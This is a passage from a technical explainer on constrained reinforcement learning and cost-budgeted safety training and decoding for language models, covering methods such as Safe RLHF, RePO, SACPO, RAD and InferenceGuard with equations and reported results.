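If the step caused damage, the logarithm is $-\infty$. If the step was harmless but every action in the next state $s'$ is already known to be unsafe, the last term is $-\infty$. Either way, the agent permanently rules out the action in the state it started from. Information about dead ends thus spreads backwards from state to state, and the agent can learn to turn away several steps before the damage would occur. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives a Bellman equation for the ideal barrier function, which provides a basis for learning the function from observed damage one step at a time.

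This update does not use rewards, so a high reward cannot outweigh a known danger. Castellano and colleagues tested the method in a small maze where bumping into a wall counted as damage. They trained 1,000 agents with it and 1,000 with ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Both groups learned the route at a similar speed. The agents with a barrier function eventually stopped hitting walls, but the ordinary agents never did because they chose a random action 10% of the time, even though their reward for a collision was $-\infty$. Some agents learned to take a long detour around a narrow corridor where two of the four possible moves led into a wall.

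An agent can learn about a wall from a single collision because the same move always has the same result. But if an action causes damage only once in a million tries, the agent will treat it as safe until the damage occurs.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, extend the idea to agents that may suffer a limited number of damaging steps. For each state and action, they define the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$, the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of staying within its limit. It satisfies the recursion

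$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}_D(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_D$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way to $s'$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a shortcut is harmless 99% of the time, and that the agent can then finish without damage. The other 1% of the time, it causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent in a place where even the best continuation could cause another. The minimal budget is then the larger of 0 and $1+1$, which is 2. An agent with a remaining budget of 1 must avoid the shortcut, however unlikely the bad outcome is. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on the current state and remaining budget is safe exactly when it gives zero probability to every action whose minimal budget exceeds what is left.

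To calculate $k_*$, the agent needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, it is enough to sample each pair of state and action $N$ times, where

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{\beta}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\beta$ is the accepted probability of missing an outcome for at least one state-action pair. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\beta=0.01$ and $\mu=0.001$, this requires about 15,900 samples per pair, or 6.4 million in total. If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, the total is 6.4 billion.

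Castellano and colleagues consider this efficient, because an agent needs fewer samples to detect that an outcome is possible than to estimate its probability accurately. But the designer can be 99% confident, rather than certain, of having found a set of policies that are safe with probability one. Even that requires the assumed value of $\mu$ to be correct, and no positive value is correct for the car in Gaussian wind. With a language model, a developer can restart from any partial answer, but there are far too many partial answers to sample them all.

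### How hard the best policy is to compute

Even when the costs and transitions are known exactly, finding the best policy can take too long. McMahan and Zhu's hardness result for limits that hold at every step applies even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs. At each step, the agent either takes an item with a known reward and cost or leaves it, as in the knapsack problem.

The exact algorithm lists every running total that an agent could reach without taking an action that might exceed the budget. It then solves an ordinary MDP whose states include these totals. Fifteen choices can produce up to $2^{15}=32{,}768$ different totals, and the calculation took about a minute at this size. Each further choice can double the number of totals.

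The task is much easier if many sequences of actions lead to the same total cost. If all costs are nonnegative multiples of 0.1 and the budget is 10, the agent can reach at most 101 different totals within the budget, however long the episode is. McMahan and Zhu's approximation method rounds costs down so that more sequences share a total. With a tolerance of 10%, it solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. Because rounding down underestimates costs, the resulting policy can exceed the budget by up to the tolerance.

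With two or more constraints, finding any feasible policy is NP-hard, so settling for a near-optimal reward does not help. These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems may be easier. They still matter when a neural network fails to learn a safe policy, because the failure doesn't prove that no such policy exists.

Part of the difficulty is that an action may fit within the remaining budget but lead to a state where every further action exceeds it. If every state offers an action with zero safety cost, an agent can stay within budget by checking only its next action, because it can always choose the zero-cost one. A language model has such an action if ending the answer never adds to the safety cost.

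### Violations during training

All these conditions concern the final policy. An augmented agent learns about the penalty by exceeding its cost budget, so it must violate the constraint many times before it learns to satisfy it. Sootla and colleagues state that their method does not address these violations. Agents with a barrier function also must suffer damage before they can avoid it, although the violations in the maze levelled off.

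Sootla and colleagues later tried to reduce violations with Simmer, the method that starts training with a strict budget and raises it gradually. One version uses a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a simpler relative of the PID controller for multipliers. In its basic form, it changes the budget $d_k$ after each round of training:

$$d_{k+1}=d_k+K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_i e_i,\qquad e_k=d_k^{\text{ref}}-c_k.$$

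$d_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the scheduled budget for round $k$, and the sum covers recent rounds. $c_k$ is the highest episode cost in the round for an almost-sure constraint, and the average episode cost for an expected-cost constraint. The algorithm also caps the size of each change.

In their pendulum experiment, Sootla and colleagues used $K_P=0.01$ and $K_I=0.005$. With a scheduled budget of 15 and a highest cost of 12 in the first round, the error is 3 and the budget rises by 0.045. If one episode in the next round has a cost of 25, the error is −10 and the budget falls by 0.135. They found that these low values kept the controller from overreacting to single violations.

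The other version uses Q-learning instead of a timetable to decide, after each round, whether to move one step up or down a list of budgets or stay put. If costs are clearly above the current budget, the Q-learner receives a reward of 2 for moving down and −1 for moving up or staying. If costs are clearly below the budget, it receives 2 for moving up, 1 for staying and −1 for moving down. If costs are close to the budget, it receives 1 for either moving up or staying.

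On the pendulum with an almost-sure constraint, both versions exceeded the budget in fewer episodes than the augmented agent on a fixed budget. The PI version did better, but it had the advantage of a schedule chosen in advance. Neither version prevented a burst of violations at the start of training.

The larger experiments used Safety Gym and a limit on average cost, so they don't show how well Simmer enforces an almost-sure constraint. Sootla and colleagues combined the schedule with a PID multiplier and raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. On tasks where two kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push objects, the combination earned about the same return as the PID multiplier alone and generally had lower safety costs, both per episode and over the whole of training. Results on the pushing task were unstable, with returns of about 15 in some training runs and 5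 in others.

In a simpler test with a limit on average cost, adding the remaining budget to the state prevented almost all violations of that limit, so the schedule was unnecessary. The schedule also requires more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each budget.

Simmer has no formal safety guarantee. According to Sootla and colleagues, methods that eliminate violations during training typically need strong assumptions, such as a finite set of states, partial knowledge of the environment or a policy that is safe from the start. They see no way to avoid the initial burst of violations without such assumptions. McMahan and Zhu describe learning a feasible policy without any violations during training as an important open question.

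## Training a language model under a cost constraint

In the pendulum task, the safety cost was calculated from an angle. No such formula exists for text, so developers have to estimate the cost from human judgements, and any errors in the estimate carry over into the constraint.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) present what they believe is the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method trains a reward model and a cost model, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost within a budget. Most later work on training language models under a cost constraint builds on this method or is meant to fix its weaknesses.

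### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which of two answers they prefer overall. If the prompt is "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Dai and colleagues removed this decision by having annotators rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Before ranking, the annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm.

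Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of judgements, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry comparison described earlier. The cost model $C$ learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. Its scores are positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. If $y_h$ is the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and the label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a safe one, training minimises the average of

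$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores. The other two fix the zero point, which comparisons alone leave open. Suppose the cost model gives "Just mix them" a score of 3 and "Never mix them" a score of −2. The three terms add up to about 0.18. If both scores rise by 10, the first term stays the same, but the last one jumps from 0.13 to 8, because the model now gives a safe answer a score of 8. The labels therefore make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers, so a budget of zero has a meaning.

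However, the labels do not prevent negative costs. A clear refusal might score −10, which counts as ten units of unspent budget under the constraint.

### The constraint and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues start from a strict requirement: every answer the model might give to any prompt should have a cost of at most zero. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replace it with a limit on the average:

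$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d.$$

The average is over both the prompts $x$ and the sampled answers $y$. (Dai and colleagues write the budget as $-d$, so their $d$ has the opposite sign.) A negative budget adds a safety margin, because the average cost must then be well below zero, on the harmless side. Since refusals have negative costs, some policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero, as multiplier methods require.

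Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier. The language model learns from a weighted combination of the two scores, with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the reward and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the negative of the cost. With $\lambda=0.5$, the reward has two thirds of the weight, and with $\lambda=4$ it has a fifth. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the reference model, the version that training started from. The multiplier changes according to

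$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar C_k-d\big),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. With a budget of −3, an average cost of −1, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.04$, the logarithm rises by 0.04 and the multiplier by about 4%, to 0.52. The use of logarithms keeps $\lambda$ above zero, whereas the ordinary update can reach zero and stop penalising harm altogether.

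### Three rounds of training in 2023

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small, 7-billion-parameter model that followed instructions but had little safety training. In each of three rounds, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

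| Round | Budget | Starting multiplier | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 85.9% |

Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of its answers after round three. Round one lowered costs across the whole distribution, round two further reduced the number of harmful answers, and round three mainly improved helpfulness. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These results show that a budget on average cost can greatly reduce harm in a model with weak safeguards. But some answers were still harmful, and Dai and colleagues had built the evaluation set themselves.

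To test whether the adjustable multiplier mattered, the researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's comparisons of the models' answers. The cost model's design also mattered, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

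Dai and colleagues contrast their method with industrial practice at the time. They cite technical reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on using adversarial prompts in RLHF, and Meta's Llama 2, whose developers had to weight the objectives by hand. Neither practice, as they describe it, involves a cost budget that training must meet. *Safe RLHF* covers only single-turn conversations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images.

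### How safe answers pay for harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets low-cost answers to one type of prompt offset high-cost answers to another. Suppose the budget is 1, two types of prompt are equally common, and the model's answers have a cost of 0 on the first type and 2 on the second. The average cost is 1, so the model meets the limit even though the cost of every answer to the second type is twice the budget. The multiplier does not change, because its updates depend only on the average cost.

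Whether the model stays within the budget also depends on the mix of prompts. If the higher-cost type makes up three quarters of prompts after deployment, the average cost rises to 1.5 and exceeds the budget, even though the model has not changed.

Negative costs make this worse. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation" and give an example with two answers that cost −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 is below a budget of zero, although one of the answers is harmful. Markov's inequality no longer limits the share of very harmful answers, because it requires nonnegative costs. If 90% of answers cost −10 and 10% cost 40, the average is −5, which is still within the budget. A model can even lower its average, without benefit to anyone, by reducing the cost of refusals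 that were already safe.

Peng and colleagues tested this on training prompts for which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to improve safety on these prompts, as one would expect if the constraint was satisfied from the start.

### Penalising each violation

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sets negative costs to zero before averaging:

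$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ -\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),0)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ weights the penalty for moving away from it. Safe answers can't compensate for harmful ones in the last expectation. Moghimi and Ávila Pires later used the same kind of target, the expected excess, for robots.

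In each training step, RePO samples a batch of answers and splits them by whether their cost is above zero. Answers with a cost of zero or less contribute only their reward. The others contribute a weighted combination of reward and cost, as in Safe RLHF. With the costs of −10 and 5 from the example, Safe RLHF would lower its multiplier because the average is below zero. RePO would calculate an average excess of 2.5 and, with a step size of 0.1, raise its $\lambda$ from 2 to 2.25. It would train the first answer purely for helpfulness and give the second answer's cost about two thirds of the weight. Because the penalty $\lambda$ never falls, it needs an upper limit.

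Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method based on direct preference optimisation. They used Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, a smaller and newer model.

| Model and training | Change in reward score | Average cost | Within limit (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, initial | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
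| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, initial | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show compensation. On Llama 3.2-3B, the average cost was almost 7 below the limit, yet 23% of answers exceeded the limit. RePO reduced this share to 8.5% and kept the reward score slightly above its starting point. SACPO was more helpful, raising the reward score by 2.90 on this model, but nearly half of its answers were over the limit. On Alpaca-7B, RePO had the best results in every column.

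The percentages from the cost model probably make methods that train against it look safer than they are. RePO and Safe RLHF both trained with the cost model that later scored their answers. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, but GPT-4o rated SACPO safer. GPT-4o judged 28% of RePO's answers unsafe. Its ratings covered answers to a different set of prompts, mostly harmful or controversial instructions, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

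Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of setting negative costs to zero, because this is the main difference between the algorithms. But they also scaled RePO's reward term down to a tenth on Alpaca-7B and a twentieth on Llama 3.2-3B, and they list no scaling for Safe RLHF. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from giving less weight to reward. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with the published model from Safe RLHF's first round, not with the safer model from its third.

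RePO also doesn't achieve the strict constraint it starts from. Softmax never gives a harmful answer a probability of exactly zero, so the ideal penalty would grow forever. With a capped penalty, RePO makes harmful answers rarer but can't rule them out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces the multiplier with a penalty, but keeps the penalty fixed from the start.

### Preference optimisation with a cost limit

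Safe RLHF is expensive because it needs a reward model, a cost model and repeated sampling from the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids most of this by training the language model on the comparisons themselves. It relies on a formula for the best policy when a penalty of weight $\beta$ keeps the model close to a reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the version with a cost constraint:

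$$\pi_{\lambda}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Without a constraint, $\lambda$ is zero, and the formula can be solved for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. As *Suan* (2026) explains, this makes the Bradley-Terry probability a function of the language model's probabilities, so developers can fit the model to the preference data without a separate reward model or new samples.

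With a constraint, the exponential splits into a factor for reward and a factor for cost. SACPO uses this to train in two stages, first on helpfulness comparisons and then on safety comparisons. The second stage uses the model from the first as its reference model and replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$. Peng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and $\beta/\lambda$ to 0.0125, so $\lambda=4$. They fixed $\lambda$ in advance, so training did not adjust it to the budget. On Llama 3.2-3B, the resulting model had an average cost of 4.12, which exceeded even the limit on average cost.

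A small example shows how $\lambda$ and the budget are related. Suppose the reference model chooses with equal probability between a harmful answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, and a refusal with zero reward and cost. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$, the best policy gives the harmful answer 88% of the time, at an average cost of 1.76. To meet a budget of 0.5, it can give the harmful answer at most 25% of the time, which it reaches at $\lambda\approx0.77$. Raising $\lambda$ to 2.23 reduces this to 0.1%, but no finite $\lambda$ makes it zero. Because of the penalty for leaving the reference model, the policy therefore can't satisfy an almost-sure constraint unless the reference model already gives harmful answers zero probability.

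Other methods differ mainly in how they choose $\lambda$. According to *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), one-shot safety alignment uses the closed-form solution to calculate the best $\lambda$ before training, while C-DPO updates it by gradient steps between rounds of DPO. SafeDPO needs only one stage of training. It adds safety labels to the pairs of answers and one safety setting to the DPO algorithm. *BSO* (2026) points out that C-DPO and one-shot safety alignment still use reward and cost models to construct their training data.

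*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also combines DPO with a limit on expected cost. Much like *Safe RLHF*, it justifies this choice by arguing that a limit on every possible response is hard to satisfy with a neural network. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits C-DPO with explicit safety guarantees, but Zhang and colleagues classify its constraint as risk-neutral, which means it does not specifically control rare, severe harm.

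### Limiting the worst answers

Recent methods try to control the whole distribution of costs, or its upper tail, without requiring that every answer be safe. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model with a reference model at every cost level. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for

$$\Pr\big(C_{\text{new}}>z\big)\le\Pr\big(C_{\text{ref}}>z\big)\quad\text{for every }z.$$

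In the earlier example, the reference model's answers cost 0 in 90% of cases, 4 in 8% and 50 in 2%, for an average of 1.32. A new model whose answers cost 60 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise has an average cost of only 0.6, so it looks safer under an expected-cost constraint. However, it fails the dominance condition because the reference model never gives an answer that costs more than 50. A version of the method that puts more weight on selected parts of the distribution controls a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

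The condition is relative to the reference model, so a poor reference model makes it weak. A new model could satisfy the condition by copying the reference exactly, including the 2% of answers that cost 50. Developers who want an absolute limit on severe harm would need a reference model, or a target distribution, that already meets that limit.

Zhang and colleagues instead apply a risk measure at every token. Their method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment, uses nested risk measures. For each partial answer, it calculates the risk from the worst continuations, then uses the result in the calculation for the previous token. This can be much stricter than applying CVaR once to complete answers. Suppose two successive choices each go wrong with probability 10%, independently, and the answer has a cost of 1 if both do and 0 otherwise. The average cost is 0.01, and the average over the worst 10%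 of complete answers is 0.1. The nested calculation gives 1, because the worst 10% of first choices are the bad ones, and after a bad first choice the worst 10% of continuations all have a cost of 1.

The nested version has the advantage of satisfying a Bellman equation, so training can improve the model token by token. Like SACPO, it trains for helpfulness before safety. Zhang and colleagues report that it significantly reduced rare, severe harm while keeping the model helpful. However, a strict nested limit could make a model overly cautious, because it treats a sequence of unlikely mistakes as if each were certain.

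Some work uses CVaR without setting a cost limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as maximising the average reward of the worst share of responses. This improves poor responses but does not show whether the harm they cause stays below a chosen threshold.

Evidence from robotics suggests that success in limiting cost depends on which alternatives the agent has. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines methods for limiting average cost in eight simulated tasks. In the four navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to bring down the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. In the four locomotion tasks, safe episodes were frequent and earned high rewards, so limiting the cost of the worst episodes was feasible. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether a prompt has an answer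 that is both useful and safe. A question about household chemicals usually has one, but a request for working instructions to poison someone does not, so a strict limit there necessarily removes all the helpfulness the reward model would have credited.

### Costs for complete answers and costs for tokens

Safe RLHF and RePO compute the safety cost by scoring the complete answer, and assign it all to the last token. This works for methods that use a Lagrange multiplier, which need only the average total cost, but not for methods that track the remaining budget, because the budget doesn't change until the answer ends. For example, with a budget of 4 and no discounting, a 100-token answer with a cost of 5 leaves the remaining budget at 4 until the last token, when it drops to −1.

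Both methods also add a small term to the cost at each token to keep the model close to its reference. If a developer calculated the remaining budget from this combined cost, the budget would change throughout the answer, but the changes would reflect how far the model had moved from its reference, not how harmful the text was.

A critic can predict the final cost of an unfinished answer, but the prediction depends on how the model is likely to continue. After "You could mix them", the predicted cost is high if the model tends to give instructions and low if it tends to add "only if you wanted to poison yourself". The prediction can fall as the answer continues, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from the budget as if the cost had already been incurred. An exact calculation is also infeasible. In their paper on inference-time alignment, Chittepu and colleagues note that deriving next-token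 probabilities from the best policy for complete answers requires a sum over all possible continuations.

A developer would need a cost model that scores partial answers to make the budget informative. One option is to set each token's cost to the change in score that it causes. If the prefixes of "Just mix them" score 0, 2 and 5, the token costs are 0, 2 and 3, which sum to the whole answer's score. But a closing warning that lowers the score would again have a negative cost.

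Charging only for new highs avoids this problem:

$$c_t=m_t-m_{t-1},\qquad m_t=\max\big(0,\,C(x,y_{1}),\,\dots,\,C(x,y_{1:t})\big),\qquad m_0=0.$$

These costs are never negative, and their total is the highest score of any prefix, or zero if no score is positive. An answer therefore stays within the budget exactly when no prefix scores above $d$. The drawback is that a misleading prefix uses up budget permanently. For example, "You could mix them" might score 5 and break a budget of 4 before the rest of the sentence makes clear that it is a warning.

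The scores must also be accurate for unfinished text. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on complete answers, so it had no labels for unfinished ones. Annotators could mark where each answer becomes harmful, but they would have to agree on the point, and they already disagreed about a third of the time when they compared complete answers.

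## Enforcing a cost budget while a language model generates text

Training builds the constraint into a model's weights, so a developer who changes the budget or the cost model has to train again. Inference-time methods control which of the model's sampled texts reach the user, without changing the weights. By checking answers before releasing them, these methods can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero if the cost model recognises it as harmful, which training a softmax model can't do.

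### How InferenceGuard searches for an answer

Ji and colleagues released InferenceGuard in 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, in 2026. The method applies the safety-augmented MDP to a language model with fixed weights. Ji and colleagues decided against a Lagrange multiplier because the standard algorithms need gradients from the language model and a multiplier is hard to tune for an almost-sure constraint.

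InferenceGuard builds on beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, extends them and drops the weakest. With the settings from the 2025 experiments, it works like this:

1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, starting from the prompt or from the partial answers kept so far.
2. Subtract each continuation's safety cost from its remaining budget $z$, using the same rescaled update as Sauté RL.
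3. Give each candidate that passes a safety check its expected task cost as a score, and give every other candidate a large penalty $n$.
4. If no candidate passes, sample once more, without the tokens that appeared in the failed candidates.
5. Keep the 32 candidates with the lowest scores and return to step 1, until the answers end or reach 128 tokens.
6. Return the answer with the lowest score.

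A full-length answer takes four rounds. The starting budget is 10 and the discount factor is 0.999, so a cost at token 128 is discounted to 88% of its original value.

The safety check depends on what the cost model can score. If it can score partial answers, the program can simply check whether $z$ is positive. If it can score only complete answers, a critic has to predict how the answer will end. When both are available, the score combines them:

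$$E=\begin{cases}c_{\text{now}}+\eta\,v & \text{if } q>0.5 \text{ and } z>0,\\ n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_{\text{now}}$ is the task cost of the text so far. The critic predicts $q$, the probability that the answer will finish within budget, and $v$, the answer's final task cost. The constant $\eta$ sets the weight given to these predictions.

Suppose that a search has four candidates after the first block and keeps two (the numbers are invented):

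| Candidate | Remaining budget $z$ | Predicted chance of finishing within budget $q$ | $c_{\text{now}}+\eta v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 0.95 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 7 | 0.70 | −5 | −5 |
| C | 4 | 0.30 | −8 | $n$ |
| D | −1 | 0.02 | −9 | $n$ |

The search keeps candidates B and A. It drops C, which is more helpful and still has budget left, because the critic predicts that it will exceed the budget. Once the answer is complete, no prediction is needed, and the score is the actual task cost if $z$ is positive and $n$ otherwise.

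The resampling in step 4 changes the model's next-token probabilities. For each position in the block, the program records which tokens the failed candidates used there and lowers their scores before the softmax:

$$y_t\sim\text{SoftMax}\big(W o_t-n_2\,\mathbf{1}[F_t>0]\big).$$

$F_t$ counts how often each token appeared at position $t$ in failed candidates, and $n_2$ is large enough to rule those tokens out. If every failed candidate began with "You" or "To", the next attempt has to begin with a different token, such as "Sorry".

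If the second attempt also fails, the search continues with the unsafe candidates and can return an answer that exceeds the budget. A developer could prevent this by checking the final answer and replacing it with a fixed refusal if it exceeds the budget. If the refusal itself fits the budget, every answer would then stay within it according to the cost model, and the quality of the search would affect only how often the user gets a refusal.

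### Training the critic on the base model's responses

The critic is a network of about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the language models in the experiments. Its inputs are the hidden states and the remaining budget. To train it, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses from the base model for each training prompt and scored the complete responses. Every position in a response served as a training example with two targets: whether the response finished within budget, and its final discounted task cost. One output, or "head", learns the first target with a cross-entropy loss, and another learns the second with a squared error.

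Temporal-difference learning, the usual alternative, would train the critic towards its own estimate at the next step and mix the penalty and the task cost in a single value. With separate heads, a developer can change $n$ without retraining, because $n$ is used only to compute the score.

The critic predicts what the base model would do on its own, but during generation the search selects among the model's continuations. If 40% of the base model's continuations from a partial answer would stay within budget, the critic's 0.5 threshold rejects that partial answer, even though a search over 128 continuations would almost certainly find a safe one. The critic may also be less accurate on the candidates it scores during the search, because the search favours text with unusually high rewards, which may be rare among the base model's own responses.

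### Safety, reward and time in the 2025 experiments

Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 37,400 training and 3,400 test samples. They used Alpaca-7B, the model Safe RLHF started from, and Beaver-7B-v3, the model produced by its third round. The baselines were designed to maximise reward alone, so the researchers added a safety term to each. Best-of-N generates $N$ complete answers and returns the highest-scoring one. ARGS chooses each token by combining the model's own probability with a reward score. RE-Control uses a value network to adjust the model's hidden states during generation.

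The "multiplier" versions rank candidates by task cost plus 5 times the safety cost, and the "augmented" versions use the remaining budget and the penalty. These are the results from the 2025 version of the paper:

| Model and method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Best-of-500, multiplier | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
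| Best-of-500, augmented | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% | 32 |
| Beam search, augmented | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% | 39 |
| ARGS with cost model only | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 78 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 alone | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
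| Beam search, augmented | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

All the beam searches in the table used 128 candidates. Augmented beam search and InferenceGuard without the critic shared the same block length and kept the same share of candidates, so the main difference between them is the second attempt with blocked tokens. On Alpaca-7B, the second attempt raised the share of answers within budget from 58.9% to 88.1%, and the critic added another 3 percentage points. Doubling the number of beam-search candidates to 256 raised the share only to 61.8% and took 82 seconds per answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from forcing the model away from wording that had failed, a step that has no counterpart in the theory of safety-augmented MDPs.

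This step lowered the mean reward on Alpaca-7B from 8.29 to 7.08, which is still above the base model's. Ji and colleagues argue that sampling whole blocks from the base model keeps the text natural, but this argument is weaker once the program removes the model's preferred tokens. One of their sample answers, a refusal to explain a cyberattack, is in broken English. On Beaver-7B-v3, the search took no longer than plain beam search, which suggests that it rarely needed a second attempt.

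The multiplier versions again show that the average cost can be low even when many answers exceed the budget. On Alpaca-7B, beam search with a multiplier had a much lower mean cost than the augmented version (−1.02 against 0.64), yet fewer of its answers were within budget. It kept reducing the cost of answers that were already safe, which also lowered their reward. But the multiplier was 5 in nearly all the tests, so the comparison doesn't show how a well-chosen one would perform. In one run of Best-of-500 with a multiplier of 10, 54.0% of answers were within budget.

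The reported costs may conflict with the method's assumption that costs are nonnegative. Alpaca-7B exceeded the budget of 10 on 70% of its answers, so its mean total cost would be at least 7 if no cost were negative, but the cost column lists 1.33. Either the column measures something other than accumulated cost, or large negative costs offset the positive ones. In both cases the cost model must have given some scores below zero, which violates the assumption unless the program sets such scores to zero. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so the 100% for Beaver-7B-v3 measures compliance with that model's scores.

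### Why the remaining budget did not help token-by-token decoders

Ji and colleagues also considered adding the remaining budget to ARGS and RE-Control, which commit to one token at a time, but found it ineffective and left these versions out of the comparison. While $z$ is positive, the reshaped cost equals the ordinary task cost, so the budget doesn't affect which token is chosen. Once $z$ is negative, every continuation incurs the same penalty, and the decoder can't replace an earlier token.

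At best, such a decoder could block the token that would exceed the budget, but the words before it might leave no sensible way to finish the sentence. Beam search keeps other partial answers that it can continue instead, and a critic can penalise a partial answer while there is budget left. When ARGS selected tokens by safety cost, it reached fairly high safety rates, but mostly by producing very short answers, and its mean reward on Alpaca-7B was close to zero.

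### Fitting one multiplier to a budget

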